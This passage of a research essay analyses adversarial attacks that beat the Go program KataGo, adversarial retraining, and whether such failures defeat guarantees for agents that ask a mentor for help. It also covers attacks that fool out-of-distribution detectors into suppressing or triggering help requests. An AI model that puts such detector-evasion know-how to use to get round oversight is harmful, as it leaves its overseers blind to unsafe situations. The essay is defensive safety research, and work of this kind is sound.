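Tseng and colleagues also beat the December 2023 network with an attack that doesn't use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the new network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is enough search for KataGo to play better than any human.

In this gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives, and KataGo loses the game. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives an input that marks the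 moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

The gift attack is much less robust to search than the cyclic attack, and its win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits. The damage always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a slightly deeper search finds it. In the cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

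The gift attack relies on superko, which a player doesn't learn about by studying rings, so it can't show how far training on rings generalizes. It does show that fixing one weakness leaves unrelated ones in place. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misevaluate the gift positions, although the gift adversary never beat the 2022 network, even at 4 visits. After he added positions from the gift adversary's games to self-play, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The next adversary used a ring, so we don't know whether a variation of the gift attack would still work.

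### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had only a few kinds of rings to train it on. To cover more, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the retrained KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

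Each retrained network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it practised with. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included those games. The retraining reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat. The final network lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human.

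But the final network was still vulnerable to new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues tested it against the last adversary in the series, which it had not practised against, and two others that they trained without using any of the intermediate networks.

| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate against the final network |
|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | Adversary from the eighth round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
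| New adversary | Early adversary that did not yet use rings | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Another new adversary | Original cyclic adversary | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. The new adversary with the 81% win rate had the same starting point as the gift adversary, so it could have learned a different attack. It still learned to capture rings, even though its opponent had trained against that attack for nine rounds.

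### Rings that look alike to people

The adversaries varied the ring and the group inside it from round to round. One built a very large group inside KataGo's ring, and several later ones built small ones. Two used inner groups with ko fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones. The last adversary in the series usually put a small diamond inside a square ring. The 81% adversary made an elongated ring out of pairs of stones that normally connect safely, and left many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move.

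Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to human players. The defence is usually to capture the weak group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured, and someone who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. But the networks' learned representations, they write, "do not appear to generalize smoothly between these variations".

This conclusion rests on game results. Tseng and colleagues did not compare the networks' activations for different kinds of rings, as Wang and colleagues had done for boards with and without a ring. A network might not recognise a new ring, or it might recognise the ring but misjudge another detail, such as how a ko fight will end. In either case, it fails to apply what it learned to a problem that people would consider the same.

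Whether the new losing positions are close to the old ones depends on how we measure distance. Two rings from different games can differ by dozens of stones, so they may be far apart if we count differing points. They are close if we compare what the player has to do to survive. Retraining teaches the network some of this second kind of similarity, since it learns to handle one adversary's rings on boards that were not in its training data. But it treats fewer positions as similar than people do.

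### How much of the lesson carries

The training gives some protection against other kinds of rings. Tseng and colleagues also tested the networks from the nine rounds against the ring adversary trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. None of them had trained against it, but they got steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving.

*Beyond the Board*, a post by the same team, says that the robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries". Given the improvement over the first four rounds, this is too strong as a general statement. But it fairly describes the results against adversaries trained against the retrained network itself, because their training targets the weaknesses that remain after retraining.

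The adversaries' win rates therefore show that gaps remain and that an attacker can find them, but they do not measure how common the gaps are. A network that handled 99% of all possible rings correctly could still lose most of its games to an opponent that always built one of the others. Measuring how well the training generalizes on average would require testing the network on a broad sample of new ring positions that no adversary had selected.

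The gaps also appear in more than one network. The last adversary in the series had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 visits. That network and the one the adversary trained against had been trained on different sets of rings, and both still had trouble with this adversary's ring.

Failing to find a new attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new adversaries did poorly against KataGo at 16 or more visits, which made the defence look successful. But the last adversary beat the networks from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining a mediocre strategy.

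### Defence is cheap and attack is expensive

Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

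It is less clear whether retraining makes the next attack require more computation. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate than against the original KataGo. The team's summary of the later work, also called *Beyond the Board*, also reports that new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. But the adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of further training, about a quarter of what the two before it had needed, and it won more often. Tseng and colleagues attribute the December 2023 attack's heavy use of computation to a slow training schedule and an awkward ring shape. These figures also exclude the computation used to train the adversary that each one started from.

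The nine rounds suggest that the extra protection depends on search. The new adversary that started without rings won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. But after 1,401 GPU-days it still won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. The original adversary, once it discovered rings, quickly became effective at high visit counts too. Retraining may have left the network with fewer misjudgments, or more scattered ones, which search can correct more easily. Search doesn't correct all of them, since the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

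### Would a different kind of network help?

Tseng and colleagues also tried a different network design, a vision transformer, but it too lost to cyclic attacks. They trained it from scratch on its own self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches the best human players with 32,768 visits and is superhuman with 65,536. It won two of three games against professional players.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also did very well against a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

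The same weakness appears on small boards. Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11 × 11 position that contains a ring and is winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly. A network with 16 layers should easily be able to connect distant points on such a small board, so adding more layers alone would probably not solve the problem.

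The transformer had never been trained on positions from cyclic attacks, so the experiment can't show whether training on some rings would help it with others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play itself, in which both players share the same weaknesses. They also mention concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two designs handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

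### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these experiments. Its training website announced a larger type of network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed substantial changes to run it. The site added two more strong networks in March and April 2026, and by July the April one had the highest reliable rating. By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer-based networks, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The notice reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it doesn't mention rings.

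Nobody seems to have published win rates for cyclic attacks against any of these newer networks. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with, but gives no date for the conversation. The newer networks' higher ratings are weak evidence of resistance to these attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which aren't designed to build rings. In the experiment with the transformer, more self-play made the network both stronger and more vulnerable to the original adversary. Training on rings may have given the 2026 networks better protection, but testing this would require training new adversaries against them.

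## Do these failures contradict the local-generalization assumption?

Pixel changes too small to see make Atari agents lose, and KataGo fails on new rings of stones that people would defend the same way as the old ones. Trained agents therefore fail in situations very similar to those they handle well, which seems to contradict the local-generalization assumption. The argument is that if this assumption is false, the proofs that an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor are useless.

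These failures don't contradict the assumption, because local generalization limits the harm of using the mentor's action from a nearby input, and the network's error is not the mentor's action. Suppose the ball in Pong is heading for the top of the screen, and the mentor moves the paddle up. An attacker changes every pixel's value by 0.001, and the network moves the paddle down. A human mentor wouldn't notice the change and would move the paddle up on both screens. Using the mentor's action from one screen on the other therefore does no harm, so the assumption holds.

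A counterexample would need two nearby situations in which the mentor acts differently and swapping the two actions is dangerous. The robot experiments give some weak evidence that the strange states are not like this. The runner that Gleave and colleagues blinded acted as if it faced a standing blocker, and it still won 99% of games against the blocker on the ground. Actions suited to a familiar situation were still safe in the strange one. The blinded runner isn't a mentor, but its success suggests that the payoffs had changed little and that the unblinded runner lost because of how its network responded to the difference.

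The algorithm also allows for wrong proposals. In their follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues show that the test for unfamiliar inputs can be added to any default learner whose number of mistakes is limited. The added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the risk each one can add. Hedge has such a limit if the mentor's policy belongs to a suitable class, but nobody has proved one for an ordinary deep network under attack. If an attacker can make the network err in each of 10,000 rounds, and each mistake can add 0.001 to the risk, the bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Adversarial failures are therefore a good reason not to replace Hedge with an ordinary network, even though they don't contradict local generalization.

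### When one stone changes the right move

In Go, a small change to the board can change which moves are safe. In the example from Lan and colleagues, Black can kill a white group by playing at E1. Suppose the whole game depends on this group, and White will save it if Black plays elsewhere. If we define a catastrophe as a player turning a won position into a lost one, the payoff of a move is 1 if it keeps the win and 0 if it loses it.

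A second board is identical except that Black already has a stone at E1. It is Black's turn on both boards. On the second board the group is dead, so the mentor makes a large move on the other side of the board. The same move would lose the game on the first board, so its payoff is 1 on the second board and 0 on the first, although the two differ by only one stone.

Suppose we encode a board as 722 numbers, one for each colour at each of the 361 points, equal to 1 if there is a stone of that colour there and 0 if not. The two boards are then exactly 1 apart, so the constant L in local generalization must be at least 1. L = 1 is enough for any payoffs, because two different boards are always at least 1 apart and two payoffs never differ by more than 1.

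So local generalization can't fail in Go under this encoding, but it doesn't help the agent either. With a distance threshold of 1 or more, the proof wouldn't rule out a single mistake that makes losing certain. With a threshold below 1, only an identical board counts as near, and boards from the middle of a game almost never recur, so the agent would have to ask about nearly every move.

The size of L means little by itself because it depends on the units of distance. If we divide all distances by √722 ≈ 26.9, so that no two boards are more than 1 apart, L rises to 26.9 and the two boards in the example are 0.037 apart. The possible harm, L times the distance, is still 1.

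Wang and colleagues' pairs of ring positions also differ by one stone, but that stone doesn't change the best moves or the safety of any group. Only KataGo's evaluation jumps. A good mentor would play the same move on both boards, so local generalization doesn't require an agent to treat them differently. The number of differing stones doesn't show whether an edit changes the game or only causes an error in the network's evaluation.

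The games that KataGo loses to rings do contain a jump. KataGo can ignore the threatened ring for many moves and still save it later, until one more move elsewhere loses the game. The L this requires depends partly on the mentor. A mentor who waits until the last possible moment starts saving the ring only when ignoring it again would lose the game. A more cautious mentor switches earlier, when either move would still win, and would also save the ring on all the later boards. Local generalization can therefore hold with a smaller L for the cautious mentor than for the one who waits, even if both would win every game.

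### What a better embedding costs

Plaut and colleagues respond to the problem of sudden jumps by pointing out that the local-generalization assumption only requires a suitable embedding to exist. Adding the mentor's action to the encoding always produces one, but the agent can't compute it without asking the mentor.

The opposite extreme is an embedding that anyone can use, in which every two different situations are exactly 1 apart. Local generalization again holds with L = 1 for any payoffs. But no situation is near any other, so the agent can never apply the mentor's answer in one situation to another. The embedding also needs a huge number of dimensions, because ordinary space must have at least N − 1 dimensions for N points to all be the same distance apart. The encoding of Go boards above is slightly less extreme, but it has the same effect if the goal is for the agent to avoid asking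 the mentor.

To see what lies between these extremes, consider how many questions the agent needs. In the follow-up paper's bound, the number of questions about unfamiliar inputs grows in proportion to (D/r)ⁿ, where D is the largest distance between two inputs the agent meets, r is the distance threshold and n is the number of dimensions. A mistake costs at most Lr. To keep that cost below some limit h, the agent needs r = h/L, so the number of questions grows as

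(LD/h)ⁿ.

Multiplying every distance by 10 divides L by 10 and multiplies D by 10, so the number of questions stays the same. An embedding helps only if it stretches some parts of the space more than others.

For example, suppose the input is a robot's position between 0 and 1. Moving forward is safe up to a certain point, after which its payoff falls from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.001. Stopping is always safe. The mentor moves forward up to that point and stops beyond it. Here L = 1,000. Limiting the payoff lost to a mistake to 0.01 requires a threshold of 0.00001, and covering the line then takes about 100,000 recorded answers.

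If the designer stretches only the dangerous part of the line, from length 0.001 to length 1, the line becomes about 2 units long and L falls to 1. A threshold of 0.01 is then enough, and about 200 answers cover the line. But the designer has to know where the danger begins. Otherwise the whole line has to be stretched a thousandfold, and the number of answers goes back up to 100,000.

For Go, a good embedding might record which large groups are alive. It would put the two boards from the E1 example far apart, because the white group is dead on only one of them. It would also put two rings close together if they needed the same defence, even if they differed by dozens of stones. But KataGo misjudges whether a group is alive when the group is a large ring. The existence of a good embedding therefore helps little if the agent has to learn it from the same games from which its network learned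 to misjudge rings.

### Can the agent trust its own distances?

The argument against the guarantees can be repaired by directing it at the agent's measure of similarity instead of the payoffs. Even if a suitable embedding exists, the agent has to measure distances in it to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues suggest using an out-of-distribution detector's score as this distance. For pictures or Go boards, such a detector would in practice be a neural network or depend on one, and an attacker may be able to fool it. Under this version of the argument, the theorem is correct but has a condition that no real agent meets.

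This is a much better objection, but the agent doesn't need perfect distances. Suppose its estimates are always within a factor of c of the true distance. An input that seems within r of a recorded one is then within cr, so the loss from a mistake is at most cLr instead of Lr. Overestimates make the agent ask more often, and the bound on the number of questions grows by a factor of up to cⁿ. With c = 2 and Hopper's 11 dimensions, the loss from a mistake could double, and the agent might need 2,048 times as many answers.

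Errors of limited size therefore only weaken the guarantee. The guarantee fails completely if a distant input can appear close, because then nothing limits how bad a mistake can be.

The agent comes to harm only if it proposes a bad action and also fails to ask. If these errors were independent and each occurred in 5% of rounds, both would occur in 0.25% of rounds. But they are unlikely to be independent if the detector reads the activations of the same network that proposes the action. An attacker can also search for inputs that cause both errors.

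### Applying the rule to four failures

The algorithm takes a proposed action only if the mentor took the same action for a nearby recorded input. This section applies the rule to the earlier experiments by assuming that the trained network proposes the actions and the agent has a large record of ordinary play with the mentor's answers. Nobody seems to have tried this, so most of the entries below are inferences. "Near in visitation" means that the state has appreciable probability under training.

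| Failure | Near in input norm? | Near in visitation? | Would the agent ask, using pixel or board distance? | Using activation distance? | Using its own confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Atari pixels | Yes | Altered screen: almost never. True state: yes, at first | Yes, with a threshold of about 1 (inference) | Unknown | Unknown |
| One or two added Go stones | Yes | Probably not, because of the move history (inference) | Yes, but also on most ordinary boards (inference) | Unknown | Unknown |
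| Contorted robot opponent | Unknown | Probably not (inference) | Unknown | Probably, but also for harmless opponents (inference) | Unknown |
| Cyclic group in Go | One stone from a board that KataGo judges better; distance from self-play unknown | Probably not (inference) | Yes, but also on most ordinary boards (inference) | Unknown | No |

The rule does best against altered pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.001 moves an Atari stack by 168 × 0.001 ≈ 0.17 in L2 distance, so an ordinary novelty detector with a threshold of 1 would accept the altered screen as familiar. But suppose the mentor moved up on the original screen and the network proposes moving down on the altered one. The agent then needs a nearby screen on which the mentor moved down, so the original doesn't count. Moving a ball of 4 × 4 pixels by one pixel in the newest frame changes eight pixels, which gives a distance of √8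 ≈ 2.83. If the right action depends on the ball, the agent will therefore find no screen within the threshold on which the mentor moved down, and it will ask the mentor. It will also ask whenever the ball is somewhere new.

For the added stones, a record that includes the original board gives the same protection. The mentor played E1 there, so that board can't justify KataGo's move at E11. It is harder to say whether KataGo would detect its own uncertainty. Lan and colleagues explain that the network gives E1 too little probability for 50 visits to reveal how good the move is, but that low probability doesn't show how confident the network is in E11.

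The algorithm assumes a finite list of actions, which fits the games but not the robots. A robot chooses forces for its joints from a continuous range, so it will almost never propose exactly what the mentor did before. The algorithm would have to accept similar actions, which requires a further assumption that a small change in the action causes only a small change in the risk.

An agent that measured its activations would probably notice the contorted opponent. Gleave and colleagues found that the runner's activations were unusual and typically varied more from one time step to the next than with a normal opponent, so covering them would take more recorded answers. The agent would also ask for help against the random opponent, which it beats over 99% of the time. Gleave and colleagues measured density, not the distance to the nearest case with the same action, so even this entry is uncertain.

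Confidence clearly fails as a signal of when to ask for help with rings. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring, so an agent that asked only when its confidence was low would ask too late. It is unknown whether an activation distance would work better, and this may depend on which layer the agent uses.

### Attacks on novelty detectors

Research on image classifiers indicates more directly how easily an attacker can fool a measure of familiarity. An out-of-distribution detector assigns each image a score, and the system treats images above a threshold as familiar. An attacker can raise a novel image's score so that it passes as familiar, or lower a familiar image's score so that it passes as novel. The first attack would keep an agent with a mentor from asking for help when it should, and the second would make it ask many needless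 questions.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both attacks on detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The novel images came from six other collections, including handwritten digits and textures. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random familiar image above a random novel one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

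| Detector | Novel made to look familiar, limit 2/255 | Same attack, limit 8/255 | Familiar made to look novel, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 57.8% | 3.8% | 27.9% |
| Distance to the classifier's decision boundaries | 69.5% | 17.9% | 35.5% |
| The same distance, with the ROSS defence | 81.0% | 58.8% | 59.1% |

When an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight shades, an undefended detector nearly always scores the attacked novel images as more familiar than real familiar ones. The defence, ROSS, makes 25 copies of each image with random noise, takes the median of their scores, and gives a bonus to images that score well and whose scores vary little. ROSS helps a great deal, but the defended detector is still not much better than guessing. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 82% of the attacked novel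 ones. An agent that relied on it would fail to ask about most of those attacked images.

Adding noise makes ROSS harder to attack but less accurate when there is no attack. With a different underlying score, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under the strong attack. Four times as much noise gave 84.7% and 54.3%, and ten times as much gave 58.8% and 50.5%. A mentor must therefore choose between a detector that an attacker can defeat and one that triggers requests at the wrong times even without an attack.

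These results might still be too favourable to ROSS because the main attack targeted the underlying score, not the complete detector. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack designed for the complete detector, in a smaller test with five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255, and it did less damage. One test is limited evidence that no better attack exists.

They also found that stability alone can be a misleading sign of familiarity. The test assumes that a network behaves erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so its scores should vary more when noise is added to a novel image than to a familiar one. Stability detected novel images moderately well on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 70%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes, the AUROC was only 34% and 38%, so scores were usually more stable for novel images than for familiar ones. Stoica and colleagues suggest that a network may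 be insensitive to some very unfamiliar images. The maze agent that had learned to ignore a digit failed in a similar way, because it treated a new situation exactly like an old one.

Retraining the detector may protect it better. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on out-of-distribution examples and reports an average novelty-detection score of 83.7% without attacks and 63.5% with them. A competing detector's score fell from 86.5% to 0.3% under attack. According to *HALO* (2025), making the classifier robust isn't enough. In a simple two-dimensional example with two familiar classes and two regions of outliers, the detector became robust only if training included attacks on both the familiar data and the outliers. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, an agent trained to act well under perturbations could still be a poor judge of when to ask for help.

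All of these attackers could change pixels directly. A limit of 8/255 is also about 31 times the 0.001 that was enough to harm Atari agents. An adversarial Go player can only place stones, so it can't adjust a detector's input as finely. The results therefore support the repaired objection strongly for altered observations, but less strongly for opponents who make legal moves.

### Attackers and the smooth-input condition

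The version of the guarantee that requires smooth inputs does not cover attackers who set every pixel exactly. It might still cover an adversarial opponent if the environment adds enough randomness.

Go adds no randomness to the players' moves, so ordinary self-play already comes close to violating the smoothness condition. A player has at most 362 options, counting a pass, so after any given history some next position has a probability of at least 1/362. Smoothness allows a position to be at most 1/σ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the base distribution must give this position a probability of at least σ/362. KataGo's self-play games contained about 14 billion positions. If the most likely next positions after that many histories are all different, their base probabilities add up to at least 14,000,000,000 × σ/362. That total can't exceed 1, so σ can be at most 362/14,000,000,000,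 or about 0.000000026.

With σ this small, the guarantee is useless in practice. In the follow-up paper, the bound on the added risk contains the term L × T^(−1/(2n+2))/σ. Even with L = 1 and only two dimensions, this term falls below 1 only after more than 10^45 rounds. The adversary doesn't cause this, since the same calculation applies to KataGo's games against itself. In a noisier environment, an attacker could be what makes σ small. For example, if an opponent can steer a robot into a region with a base probability of one in a thousand and keep it there on every step, σ is at most 0.001.

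The version based on the Littlestone dimension avoids this problem because it doesn't require smooth inputs. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension would be enough in general against an attacker who chooses every input exactly. Even the Littlestone version lets the attacker choose only which situations arise. The agent must still observe them correctly and measure the distances between them.

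### What if the mentor sees the true state?

Both papers assume that the mentor's answer depends on the same input the agent receives. The follow-up paper lists full observability among its limitations. An attack on observations breaks this assumption, and the consequences depend on what the mentor sees.

If the mentor sees only the altered observation, a tiny pixel change will rarely change a human mentor's answer. But if the attacker has removed a pedestrian from the picture, the mentor will also say that it is safe to drive on. The agent can then match the mentor perfectly and have no regret while both cause an accident. The theorem still holds, but its benchmark is a mentor who is no longer safe.

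A mentor who watches the street directly will give the right answer whenever the agent asks. But the agent may not ask, because the false picture of an empty street resembles many in its record where the mentor drove on. If it does ask, it records the answer with the false picture, so the record may then contain two nearly identical pictures, one with the answer "drive" and the other with "brake".

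A mentor who sees the true state can repair only part of the damage from Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step attack. Whenever the agent sees state A, the true state is B, so the mentor's answers would soon teach the agent to act as if it were in B. But when the agent sees B, the true state is equally likely to be A or B, so no policy based on the observation alone can be right more than half the time in those rounds. Since the mentor's behaviour no longer matches any policy the agent could follow, the limit on the number of mistakes no longer applies, and the only safe response is to keep asking. The mentor's contradictory answers could warn the agent that something is wrong with its observations, but the algorithm doesn't use them this way.

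An adversarial opponent in Go doesn't create this problem, because the agent and the mentor see the same board. The mentor's judgment matters more there. A person who has played for a few months might see that the ring is in danger, but another strong Go program might not, since Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings. An agent that learned from such a program could lose the ring and still have zero regret, because its mentor would have made the same moves.
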